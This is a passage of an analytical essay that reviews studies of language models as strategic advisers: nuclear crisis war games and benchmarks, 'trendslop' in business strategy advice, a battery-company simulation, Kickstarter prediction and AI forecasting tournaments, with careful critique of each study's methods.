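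All three models played under the same rules, so the rules do not explain why they differed. Claude stopped at threats against cities when it could have escalated further, and GPT-5.2 accepted defeat in open-ended games that it might have won by escalating. Payne suspects that preference training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it. Another tournament could reward negotiated settlements with points and deduct points for nuclear use. If the models still refused every concession, the explanations based on training or reputation would look much stronger.

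### How far 21 games reach

GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% in games without a deadline to 75% in games with one, but this comparison is based on twelve games. If its six wins had been distributed at random among those games, all six would have been in deadline games about 3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the two groups of games also differed in ways other than the deadline.

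Three of GPT-5.2's four open-ended games were against Claude, the strongest player in those conditions, whereas five of its eight deadline games were against Gemini. This difference in opponents does not entirely explain the change in GPT-5.2's results, because it lost all three open-ended games against Claude but won all three deadline games against it.

The scenarios with and without deadlines also had different stories. Those with deadlines included a feared nuclear attack and the overthrow of the government, which could encourage escalation even without a time limit. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline from those of the story. He reports that GPT-5.2 de-escalated in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, before he enforced the deadline, but he does not say in how many games.

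GPT-5.2 clearly behaved differently in the two groups. The average rung it chose rose from 78 to 200, while Claude's and Gemini's averages barely changed. A researcher would have to run the same story many times with and without a deadline to find out whether the deadline caused the difference.

Some of the paper's totals also conflict. Payne states in one place that opponents backed down after 18% of actions at rung 450 or above, and in another that they did so after 14%. These discrepancies don't change the main pattern, but they are a reason not to base conclusions on differences of a few percentage points. Payne describes the tournament as large enough to identify major patterns but too small for statistical confidence in every finding. He also expected newer versions to replace the tested models soon.

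### The missing human players

Payne says simulated crises can serve strategic analysis well, but only if researchers first calibrate the models against what is known about how people reason. A planner would need to know where the models choose as people do and where they differ. Payne begins to do this by comparing the games with history and theory, for example by likening GPT-5.2's tendency to underestimate aggression to human wishful thinking. But no people played the same 21 games, so the tournament does not meet Payne's condition.

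In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared how language models and national-security experts handled a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and unable to represent meaningful differences between opponents. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues write more cautiously in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) that the models "can be" more aggressive.

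The findings about particular models are now out of date, because developers have released several generations since. The design is still the right one because it gives people and models the same problem. The failure to represent different opponents is also worth testing again, since a planner usually wants to know what a particular government would do, rather than what a generic adversary would do.

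Even if chatbots closely matched experts in a war game, they might not match leaders in a real crisis. Experts in a war game do not face the consequences of their decisions, and they are not the people who would decide in a real crisis. For nuclear crises, the historical record cannot settle the question, because, as Payne points out, it covers only eighty years and contains no case of nuclear use in a crisis between great powers.

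### Playing a leader and advising one

Officials usually consult chatbots for advice, but Payne had the models act as presidents and premiers, continuing characters that somebody else had written. Gemini, playing Beta's premier, wrote that its "reputation for unpredictability is a tool". The premier's biography had already described him as unpredictable, and Claude wrote something very similar in the same role. Payne still treats such remarks as part of Gemini's strategic personality and calls the model "the Madman". Payne argues that the biographies cannot account for all of the models' distinctive behaviour, because they kept it whichever state they led. But the biographies still make it hard to tell a model's tendencies from those of its character.

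Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and at the company Scale AI cast the models as advisers instead. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 dealt with nuclear escalation, and 25 each dealt with arms control, whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, and how strongly to oppose another state's nuclear programme. The team then placed different real countries in each scenario and added sentences that increased the pressure, producing 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order each time.

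In escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers recommending nuclear threats or use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for Zhipu's GLM-4.7. Nearly all of these were threats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often, in 1.9% of its answers. Gemini also recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58% of its answers, so a single label such as "hawkish" would not describe it well.

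Both studies tested GPT-5.2. As an adviser, it recommended nuclear threats in 15% of its answers on escalation and nuclear use in fewer than one in ten thousand. As a leader with a deadline, it reached rung 450 in every game. These rates are not directly comparable, because a game contains many decisions and Payne's scoring rewarded the higher rung. But they show that how a model acts as a leader is a poor guide to the advice it would give. A fairer comparison, which neither study made, would present the same crisis to the same model twice, once as the president and once as the president's adviser.

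A model's advice on one subject also poorly predicted its advice on another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it recommended against cooperating on arms control in 54% of its answers, more often than five of the other seven models. Each of the eight models advised states against seeking nuclear weapons in at least 99% of its answers on that subject.

Jensen and colleagues also found that many answers changed when they repeated the question. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 did this on 42% of prompts and Gemini on 13%. An analyst who asked DeepSeek only once could therefore get advice to make a nuclear threat when the next run would have recommended conventional force or restraint.

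Like the rules in Payne's game, the fixed options affected the results. The team repeated a small sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra choice. On arms control, the models chose it in 14 of 24 cases, each time proposing conditional cooperation. Some answers counted as refusals to cooperate may therefore have reflected the lack of a middle option. The benchmark has no correct answers and no human answers for comparison, so it can show that models differ but not which advise well.

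### The country and the framing

An earlier CSIS project, the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, found large differences between models. Researchers wrote 400 multiple-choice scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and swapped the countries involved to collect 66,473 answers. When the only choice was whether to escalate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended force about 17% of the time and one of Meta's Llama 3.1 models about 45%.

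CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, the researchers' February 2025 summary, reports that all the models were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States, Britain and France than when advising Russia or China. Jensen and colleagues found a different order in 2026. Averaged over the eight models, the share of nuclear recommendations was lowest for the United States (10%) and highest for North Korea (31%), with China at 12% and Russia at 17%.

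These results are compatible because the models had changed and the later figures count only nuclear options. But an official who learned in 2025 that chatbots give America more aggressive advice would have been wrong to assume the same about nuclear threats in 2026. A difference between countries is also not necessarily a bias. In a sample of answers that Jensen and colleagues read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, which is sensible for an adviser to consider.

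Alarming wording had less effect than the choice of country. Jensen and colleagues added a sentence describing the situation as a threat to the state's survival and another mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear recommendations rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4 for GLM and 4 for GPT-5.2 (from 13% to 17%). The other five models showed no statistically significant change. GPT-5.2 changed far more in Payne's games. One possible reason is that an enforced deadline changes which moves win, while an alarming sentence changes only the description. Jensen and colleagues also cite research in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

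### What a planner can use

A simulated crisis can suggest moves that a planning team has missed. In Payne's games, models considered using an accidental escalation as cover for a deliberate one. One reasoned that an accident had made it look more reckless than it was, and that it could use this impression to keep its gains. Payne did not test whether experienced strategists would have overlooked these ideas, some of which are familiar from the Cold War. A team can check which ideas are new to it by listing its own before reading the transcripts. A specialist can then judge any new move on its merits, whether or not the model resembles a real leader.

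The models did not mention accidents, and this omission is useful in the same way. It can prompt a planner to ask how her government would tell a rival that a launch was unauthorised, and why the rival would believe it.

She can also use the exercise to learn which assumptions matter. She might run one crisis with and without a deadline, with another country in the lead, or with a negotiated settlement among the options, repeating each version many times because the answers vary so much between runs. If removing the deadline changes the recommendation, she should check whether the real deadline is as firm as her brief assumes. Wording can also influence advice on ordinary policy briefs, where an official can test its effect more easily.

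A briefing should not present the 95% figure as the chance that a real crisis would turn nuclear. Ten thousand more games would give a very precise estimate of how often these models reach rung 450 under Payne's rules, but not of how often real governments would do so. Researchers who use business simulations with known payoffs can at least check whether a recommended strategy made money, but nuclear planners have no such results to check against.

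## Asking leading models to choose a strategy

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) found that chatbots' strategic advice mostly did not depend on the company described to them. The models they tested kept choosing the same few fashionable strategies for very different companies, and the researchers named such advice "trendslop". Their article, *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, appeared in Harvard Business Review, a management magazine, in March 2026.

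### Seven choices between two poles

Romasanta and colleagues presented the models with business dilemmas and asked them to choose one of two options. There were seven dilemmas:

- Exploration or exploitation: look for new products and markets, or get more out of existing ones.
- Centralisation or decentralisation.
- Short-term or long-term goals.
- Competition or collaboration.
- Radical or incremental change.
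- Differentiation or commoditisation: sell something distinctive, or sell a standard product at a low price.
- Automation or augmentation: have technology do people's work, or have it help them do the work.

The seven models included GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to *AI Strategy Consulting*, the University of Duisburg-Essen's summary of the study, the team varied the kind of company, for instance from a start-up to a conglomerate. It also varied the request, from an open question to an instruction to weigh pros and cons.

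Accounts of the number of trials differ. A Fortune report by Rogelberg (2026), *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, gives 15,000 simulations, while IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI* refers to tens of thousands of requests. Even at 15,000, each model would have answered each dilemma about 300 times if the trials were spread evenly, so chance is unlikely to explain near-uniform answers.

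### What the models chose

Almost all the models recommended that companies differentiate. They nearly always chose augmentation over automation, and they recommended the long term over the short term. Neither Rogelberg nor the Duisburg-Essen summary gives the percentages, which matter because a split of 85 to 15 would leave far more room for a company's circumstances to affect the advice than one of 99 to 1.

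The models passed over cost leadership, the strategy of producing more cheaply than rivals, which the management scholar Michael Porter made a standard part of strategy teaching. According to the Duisburg-Essen summary, they also preferred long-term strategies even where short-term measures could be critical for survival. This result is the most worrying because it is clear, without waiting years for the outcome, that a company about to run out of cash must deal with that first.

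ChatGPT tended to recommend exploring new opportunities, while other models leaned towards exploiting what the company already had. The advice a manager received on this dilemma therefore depended partly on which chatbot they used.

### Adding context and improving the prompt

Better prompts and more information about the company had only a limited effect. AI Marketing Insights' newsletter, *Weekly AI Marketing Brief*, puts the effect of detailed organisational context at about 11%, but does not specify whether 11% of the answers changed or the share of fashionable answers fell by 11 percentage points.

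Whether 11% is too little depends on the companies described. A good adviser might often give the same answer to companies that differed mainly in size and industry, but a shift of 11% would be far too small if half of them clearly needed to compete on price. Anyone repeating the experiment should also reverse the order of the options, because a model that tends to pick the first one can appear to favour a particular strategy. The CSIS team randomised the order in its crisis scenarios to avoid this problem.

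A chatbot can also mention the details of a case without basing its recommendation on them. *Evaluating LLMs for Career Guidance* (2025) examined advice on computing careers in ten African countries. Several models gave generic templates even when the prompt named the country. Meta's Llama did better, mentioning local companies and government initiatives. Such references make advice more useful, but they do not show that the model would have recommended different skills for Morocco than for other countries.

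In *Exploring Bias and Flexibility in LLM Strategic Decision-Making*, Choi wrote six scenarios based on Tesla's history and presented them to models with and without the company's name. The models leaned too heavily towards technology leadership, and naming the company changed their choices. The effect of the name is hard to interpret, because a model may have learned what Tesla did and how it turned out. An unknown company with the same problem would not benefit from that history.

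Telling a model to be impartial may not help either. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) examined models' preferences among news sources and found that instructions to avoid bias did little to reduce the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets, and sometimes increased it. An instruction to "ignore management fashions" would need testing before anyone relied on it.

### Where the preference may come from

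Romasanta and colleagues attribute these choices to the training text. Business writers use "differentiation", "augmentation" and "collaboration" as praise, and "commoditisation" and "hierarchy" as criticism, so a model that has learned these associations will tend to choose the praised option. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper in *Strategy Science*, makes a related argument from the fact that language models' output is sensitive to how often patterns occur in the training data.

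This explanation is plausible, but the researchers assumed it and recorded only what the models chose. To test it, they would have had to measure how often each option is praised in the training text, or train models on different text and compare them, and outsiders can do neither with GPT-5 or Claude.

The split over exploration also suggests that the training text doesn't fully explain the models' choices. Management writers are almost as enthusiastic about innovation as about augmentation, yet some models leaned away from exploration. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so differences between models may well come from later stages of training.

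A study of brand recommendations supports this. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, compared the brands that 102 models named with the brands they recommended. Models asked to name a running-shoe brand answer Nike, but they recommend Brooks. The two answers differed in 26 of 42 product categories. The named brands were market leaders, while the recommended ones were mostly niche or specialist, so how often a brand appears in the training text cannot by itself explain the recommendations.

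Parikh then traced three openly documented training processes. The first stage, training on general text, had already linked the recommended brands with advice. Preference training then moved the models' choices by 11 to 24 points, although its data contained almost no brands. It also changed choices that didn't involve brands, such as which sauce to pick, where models switched from ketchup to pesto. Parikh suspects that the models that judge answers during preference training pass on a general taste, but has not established this.

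Later training can matter even more on political subjects. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared seven families of models before and after the later stages of training. The earlier versions were often much more neutral between countries. For six of the seven developers, later training shifted the answers toward the developer's own country or region.

Researchers could use the same method on the seven business dilemmas by putting them to an open model before and after preference training. The result would matter to users because management writing changes slowly, while a company can change its preference training with every new version. If preference training produces the bias, a tendency found in GPT-5 might be weaker or reversed in its successors.

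### Could the fashionable answer be right?

Models that recommend differentiation to nearly every company may be recommending what suits most companies. If differentiation is the better strategy for 80 companies out of 100, an adviser who recommends it to all of them will be right 80% of the time, but the advice won't help any company tell whether it is one of the other 20.

The best strategy also depends on what rivals do. If every other supermarket in a town moves upmarket, the one that stays cheap may do best. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026), a theoretical study of how companies learn from one another, warns against using an industry-wide consensus to make decisions that depend on context. Even a widely supported practice can suit some companies better than others, especially when its value depends on a company's other choices.

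A researcher needs an outside standard to tell a sound recommendation from a merely fashionable one. Trabelsi and colleagues studied bias towards AI and found that models included AI in 75% of their top-five lists of recommendations. They did not count this as bias, because nobody can say how often AI belongs on such lists.

In official US salary records, AI jobs paid 2.7% more than closely matched non-AI jobs. An AI job title added 10% to the models' salary estimates, so the estimates exaggerated a real difference.

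Romasanta and colleagues had no comparable standard and measured no outcomes. They can show that the models rarely recommended anything but differentiation, but not that it was the wrong choice for a particular company. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, 2026) argues that AI can do strategy if researchers make strategy verifiable, but not if a chief executive just asks a chatbot for the company's next move.

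### What a forced choice hides

Many companies should automate some work and give employees tools to help with the rest. A bank might automate card payments while giving its mortgage advisers software that helps them compare loans. ChatGPT sometimes recommended both options instead of choosing one, and models often did so when the researchers did not force them to choose.

Romasanta and colleagues warn that such hybrid strategies lack focus. That criticism is fair when an answer endorses everything, but an adviser who assigns each option to a different part of the business, or identifies the fact that should decide between them, gives better advice than one who picks a side. Researchers would have to read the answers to tell these cases apart. The CSIS team's small trial with "None of the above" showed how much this can matter.

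The names of the options may also have influenced the models. "Commoditisation" sounds like a failure, but much the same strategy sounds attractive when described as "making a reliable product that more families can afford". *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) addresses a similar problem in questionnaires by matching the options for desirability and allowing graded answers.

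Strategy researchers could do the same. If the preference for differentiation disappeared when both options sounded equally attractive, the models would have been responding to the label more than to the strategy. Managers would still need to know this, because they use the same labels in their prompts.

### Using a chatbot whose preferences are known

Romasanta and colleagues advise using chatbots to widen the range of options and leaving the decision to people. A chatbot can suggest alternatives, risks and the views of people the decision would affect. The manager should then ask for the strongest case for the unfashionable option, such as low prices or a short time horizon. If the chatbot recommends a hybrid, she should treat that as a warning and have the risks and benefits of each option worked out separately.

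This is sensible because a manager can check an argument for low prices against her own costs and customers. But a persuasive argument is not evidence that the option is right, since a chatbot can write one for either side on request.

More options do not guarantee a better choice either. In a randomised trial with 305 MBA students, reported in the INSEAD working paper *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, help from a language model increased the number of alternatives students generated but somewhat reduced their strategic focus. The theoretical model in *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* suggests that extra options also add little when they are alike. In the model, being able to assess ten candidate practices instead of one added about 23 times as much value when companies' practices were diverse as when they were similar.

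### From companies to governments

Chatbots may also favour popular terms in public policy, such as "prevention", "partnership" and "community-led", but the business experiment does not establish that they do. A ministry has legal duties and must consider who gains and who loses, and on subjects such as rent control the training text contains opposing views rather than one popular position.

To extend the result to policy research, a researcher would have to show that models keep choosing the same side of policy dilemmas when the questions are worded neutrally and allow qualified answers. She would also need cases in which specialists agree that the facts call for the opposite choice. To show that the advice was harmful as well as uniform, she would need evidence of how the policies turned out.

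Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Would an LLM Do?*, built decision scenarios about reducing homelessness to test whether models agreed with experts and with one another. *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) compares recommendations by models and human researchers on Chinese social security. Such comparisons can show where a model departs from specialist opinion, but they cannot expose a fashion that specialists share, which models may have picked up because specialists wrote some of their training text.

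*Street-Level AI* (2025) found a different problem when it compared how models and official scoring systems rank homeless people for services. The correlation was negligible or even negative, and the models had limited ability to predict who received services. Their rankings also varied between runs and between models, whereas a fixed preference would have produced more consistent answers. But the study tested decisions about individuals, which may not resemble choices between policies.

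GPT-4, an older model, did better at a narrower task. *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (2025) used it to score local climate policies on several quality-of-life indicators, then compared the resulting ranking with one based on human judgement. The paper provisionally concluded that such scores could serve as a starting point before analysts collected more credible data. Separate scores for each indicator also let an official see which judgement produced the ranking and replace it if it is wrong.

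A ministry can test whether a chatbot's advice responds to context without waiting for outcomes. Its specialists might describe two cities that differ in one decisive respect. One has enough shelter beds for the winter, and the other has 300 people sleeping outside six weeks before winter starts. Staff would ask 20 times about each city, in a new conversation each time, whether to spend the next grant on long-term prevention or emergency beds, reversing the order of the options half the time. If the chatbot chose prevention 19 times for the first city and 18 times for the second, its recommendation would be almost worthless as evidence of what either city should do. Results of 19 and 3 would show that it had responded to the shortage, but only in a case where the specialists already knew what mattered.

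## Strategic advice that can be scored against results

In a few settings, researchers can compare a model's choice with what happened next. These include a business game, crowdfunding campaigns that close within weeks, and public questions about coming events. The results include some of the best evidence in the chatbots' favour, but they also show that a model can do well at one task and badly at another.

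### A company with a declining product

In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) had 34 language models play Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach innovation strategy. The player runs a fictional battery maker for eight years. At the start, an established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue, and a new technology, the supercapacitor, brings in the rest. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a limited research budget between the two.

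Research on the old battery can lower its costs and improve profits, but around the fourth year, cheaper foreign competition cuts its sales whatever the player does. Supercapacitor research earns little for several years, and a single year's investment almost never pays off, but sales can grow very quickly if the technology passes a certain threshold. A player who ignores supercapacitors can finish with large profits but a weakened company, while one who switches too early loses the profits that pay for the research. Players usually do best by protecting the old business while investing modestly in the new one from early on. In the main version, they can also lose their job before the eight years end, for example if they sell only half of what they forecast in a single year.

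Descriptions of the game are available online, so they may have been in the models' training data. Allen and McDonald therefore rewrote the briefing and renamed everything distinctive. The company became EnergyCo, and the supercapacitor became the Quantum Storage Cell. They then tested the disguise on six models. Asked how to win Back Bay Battery, four gave detailed answers that matched the teaching materials. Asked about EnergyCo, none gave useful advice, and four described a game that does not exist. The new name alone evidently did not lead the models to the known solution, but the whole disguised briefing might still have been enough for a model to identify the game.

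The game has no single measure of success, so Allen and McDonald averaged three: total profit, total revenue, and supercapacitor revenue in the final year. They scaled each measure from 0 for the worst run to 1 for the best. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest average, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four beat the average score of 249 MBA students who played the game between 2018 and 2025. Early models such as GPT-3.5 did much worse than the students. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, among the newest models in the test, also fell below the students' average.

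### Why some newer models did worse

The newer models earned high profits but invested too little in supercapacitors. GPT-5 proposed pausing research on them because of "long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements". Allen and McDonald suspect that training models to excel at coding, science and conversation may have made them worse at handling uncertainty, but did not test this. By contrast, the fashionable strategies that Romasanta and colleagues collected from models generally favoured the long term over the short, so a chatbot's general advice about strategy may not predict how it would divide a budget.

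The ranking depends partly on how much each goal counts. Suppose one model scores 0.9 for profit, 0.3 for revenue and 0.1 for the new technology, while another scores 0.6 on all three. With equal weights, the second ranks first, by 0.60 to 0.43. If profit counts for 80% and the other two for 10% each, the first model ranks higher, by 0.76 to 0.60.

The standard prompt did not name a goal, so a model that pursued profit broke no instruction. Allen and McDonald also tried a prompt that asked for as much revenue as possible from the new technology while keeping the existing business profitable. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly but still trailed the leaders' results under the standard prompt, so the missing goal does not fully explain their low scores. o3-mini did worse with the new prompt because it overspent on the new technology and lost its job much earlier.

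In an easier version where players could not lose their jobs, o3-mini did noticeably worse and GPT-5.2 came first. Much of o3-mini's success in the original version came from cautious pricing, which protected it from dismissal, and it often invested very little in supercapacitors. Its original win is therefore weak evidence of foresight about technology. Most other models ranked similarly in both versions, and GPT-5 and o3 again made high profits but earned little from supercapacitors.

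The students are an imperfect comparison. They were taking a course on innovation and disruption, which probably led them to expect that the new technology would matter. They also played outside class, and Allen and McDonald cannot rule out that some of the later students used ChatGPT.

### Predicting which ventures would raise the most money

The battery market follows rules that a programmer wrote. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested models on real ventures instead. They chose 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website, and asked models and people which would raise the most.

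All 30 campaigns had started after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned the outcomes in training. The models and the people made their predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the campaigns were still open, and the researchers put the predictions in a public archive before the results were known. Both groups worked from the same summaries of about 500 words, which left out the product's name, the website and the money raised so far. This would have made the projects hard for the people to look up.

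Each of 19 models compared every pair of projects twice, with the order reversed the second time. Each model made 870 choices, and a project's number of wins determined its rank. The researchers spread the same comparisons among 346 managers, who made three each. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without digital help.

The table compares the rankings with the money the projects eventually raised. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relationship. The last column gives the money raised by each ranking's top five projects as a share of what the true top five raised.

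| Ranking | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Chance | 0 | 50% | 19% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model, and most of the GPT-5 models were close behind, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.71. Gemini's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead over the best investor is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063), because 30 projects are a small sample. In their discussion, Csaszar and colleagues put the best human's accuracy at roughly 60%. *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026), the University of Michigan's announcement, repeats this as three in five. The figure in the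 paper's own results is 67%, so the best model led by 12 percentage points rather than 19.

The managers' overall ranking was little better than chance, but they spotted the big successes. Someone with money for only five projects would have done far better with their ranking than with the best investor's. One campaign raised about $482,000, more than a third of the total for all 30, so this five-project comparison depends heavily on whether a ranking put that campaign near the top.

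The procedure may have helped the models. Each model wrote an analysis for each of its 870 comparisons, while the investors sorted 30 sheets of paper once. GPT-5 had also written the summaries, and it may have emphasised details that models can use more easily than people can. In a second test, with 26 other projects and no human participants, the models' correlations were slightly lower, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models were again among the strongest.

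When the researchers combined Gemini's ranking with the best investor's, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.67. They call this an "augmentation trap", in which human judgement makes a stronger model's predictions worse. But they merged two finished rankings, so the result does not show what would happen if an investor read Gemini's reasons and changed her mind about particular projects.

Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that money raised on Kickstarter is an incomplete measure of a venture's success. Their test also left out rivals' reactions, long time horizons and outcomes that depend on how well the decision-maker carries out the plan. They say only that a result in strategy like Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov no longer looks distant.

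The choice of model mattered a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of about 0.35, below the best investor's. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the best at predicting ventures but had done worse than the average MBA student in the battery game. Even within business strategy, a user could not have predicted a model's performance on one task from its results on the other.

### Forecasting events

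Forecasting tournaments score entrants' probabilities on questions that will have a clear answer by a fixed date. The best human entrants are often called superforecasters because their predictions are much more accurate than other people's.

AI systems quickly narrowed the gap with professional forecasters in 2026. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) still rated its professional forecasters ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In its spring tournament, Metaculus compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the best bots (automated forecasting systems) on 99 questions. The professionals won by 1.25 points, too small a margin to rule out chance, compared with about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

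The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* followed in July. ForecastBench is the institute's own continuously updated benchmark. According to Epoch AI, it combines questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, with questions generated from databases.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared improving AI systems with superforecasters' predictions from a single exercise in 2024. Another problem, raised by Dominus (2026) in *The copier line*, is that forecasters receive the current market price on the market questions, which already amounts to a forecast. By 11 August, the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and none had clearly beaten that price. Someone who copied the price would therefore have matched the best of them, but few policy questions have a market price to copy.

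On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included what Brent crude oil would cost and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data-centre development. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the competition covered only four months.

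The winner was a purpose-built bot rather than a plain chatbot. Its developer, Jeffrey Liang, says he built it in under 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing power and data. Such systems usually run on the same models as chatbots. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the extra software, called a scaffold, that guides the model through a long research process using set prompts and tools. In one trial, a system from the company FutureSearch started three helper agents and read 16 websites in the first two minutes.

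Metaculus also enters simpler bots, closer to a chatbot with web search, that give a model one standard prompt and a summary of the news. Only one of them finished in the top 20 out of 173 bots in the spring tournament. In the spring Metaculus Cup, a bot of this kind running Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, but many entrants answered only a few questions. It also came 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group.

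Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that plain models are about six months behind the specialised systems and will match top humans by the end of 2026. If so, the difference between them will soon matter less, but for now an official who types a question into ChatGPT cannot assume the answer is as accurate as the Cup winner's forecasts.

The specialised systems are much cheaper than human experts. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a British forecasting company, has worked for the British government.

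### What a track record supports

A good record lets people trust a forecaster without understanding how it works. Suppose a system has given a 70% chance to each of 100 unrelated events. If its probabilities are accurate, about 70 of the events should have happened, and the number would usually fall between 61 and 79. A count of 50 would show that the system was overconfident. Ten events would be too few to judge much by, because anything from four to nine would be unremarkable.

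The record must also include the failures. One of the developers behind the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in the market's history, but any list of the best returns is likely to include some lucky traders. A tournament is better evidence because it scores every entrant on questions chosen in advance. Luck can still decide a single tournament, but Liang's bot was also leading a separate competition for AIs when Hindustan Times reported its win.

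An excellent forecasting record may not carry over to a new subject. Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One failure it lists is their forecast in the summer of 2026, which gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, before the end of the year. Forecasters usually start from how often similar events happened in the past and adjust only slightly, which may work badly in a field changing so fast. An official preparing rules on AI should therefore give little weight to a system's record on elections or oil prices.

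### Why policy advice rarely gets a score

Suppose a city council can afford either free buses or more evening buses. A chatbot recommends free buses, the council agrees, and a year later passenger numbers have risen by 12%. Nobody can observe how many passengers the extra evening buses would have attracted, so the rise does not show whether the chatbot chose the better option. The Kickstarter study did not have this problem, because every campaign continued whatever the models predicted, and the researchers could see how much money the low-ranked projects raised. In the battery game, researchers could start again with a different strategy.

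Councillors may also disagree about what counts as success. If most of the new passengers used to walk, free buses have done little to reduce traffic, but they may still have helped poorer households. As in the battery game, the result depends on how much weight each goal gets, and councils often disagree about those weights.

Some effects will take years to appear. Free buses might influence where people live or whether they buy a car. By then, the chatbot's maker will probably have replaced the model that gave the advice, and fuel prices, jobs and housing will have changed. Specialised systems have the same problem with distant events. FutureSearch's system put the chance of halving respiratory infections in the United States by 2040 at 7%, and nobody can score that forecast for many years.

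The council could ask for a forecast of passenger numbers under each option, but could check only the forecast for the option it chose. Conditional forecasts like these have also been harder for AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. The experts it spoke to expected gradual improvement.

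An accurate conditional forecast can still mislead the council about cause and effect. Cities may be more likely to make their buses free when passenger numbers are already falling. A system could then correctly predict low passenger numbers in cities with free buses, even if the free fares had increased the number of passengers. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

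A council can sometimes get closer to such a comparison by running a pilot. It could take 20 similar districts, make buses free in ten chosen at random and add evening buses in the other ten. After a year, it could compare passenger numbers and check whether the chatbot had predicted the difference. It would still have to decide how much to value less traffic or cheaper travel, and wait to see the long-term effects.

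Officials who cannot run a pilot can ask a chatbot for predictions to check later. A chatbot that recommends free buses might also estimate passenger numbers after six months, the cost after a year and the chance that the drivers' union will object. Staff would record the predictions and score them when the results arrive. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) already publishes side-by-side forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three companies' AI systems, and tracks which questions have been settled.

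Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, suggests that making accurate forecasts may now be easier than using them in decisions. If the chatbot's predictions about buses prove accurate, the council has good reason to rely on the chatbot's next estimate of passenger numbers or costs, but much less reason to accept its view that free travel is worth the money.

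## Reading policy reports and drafting recommendations

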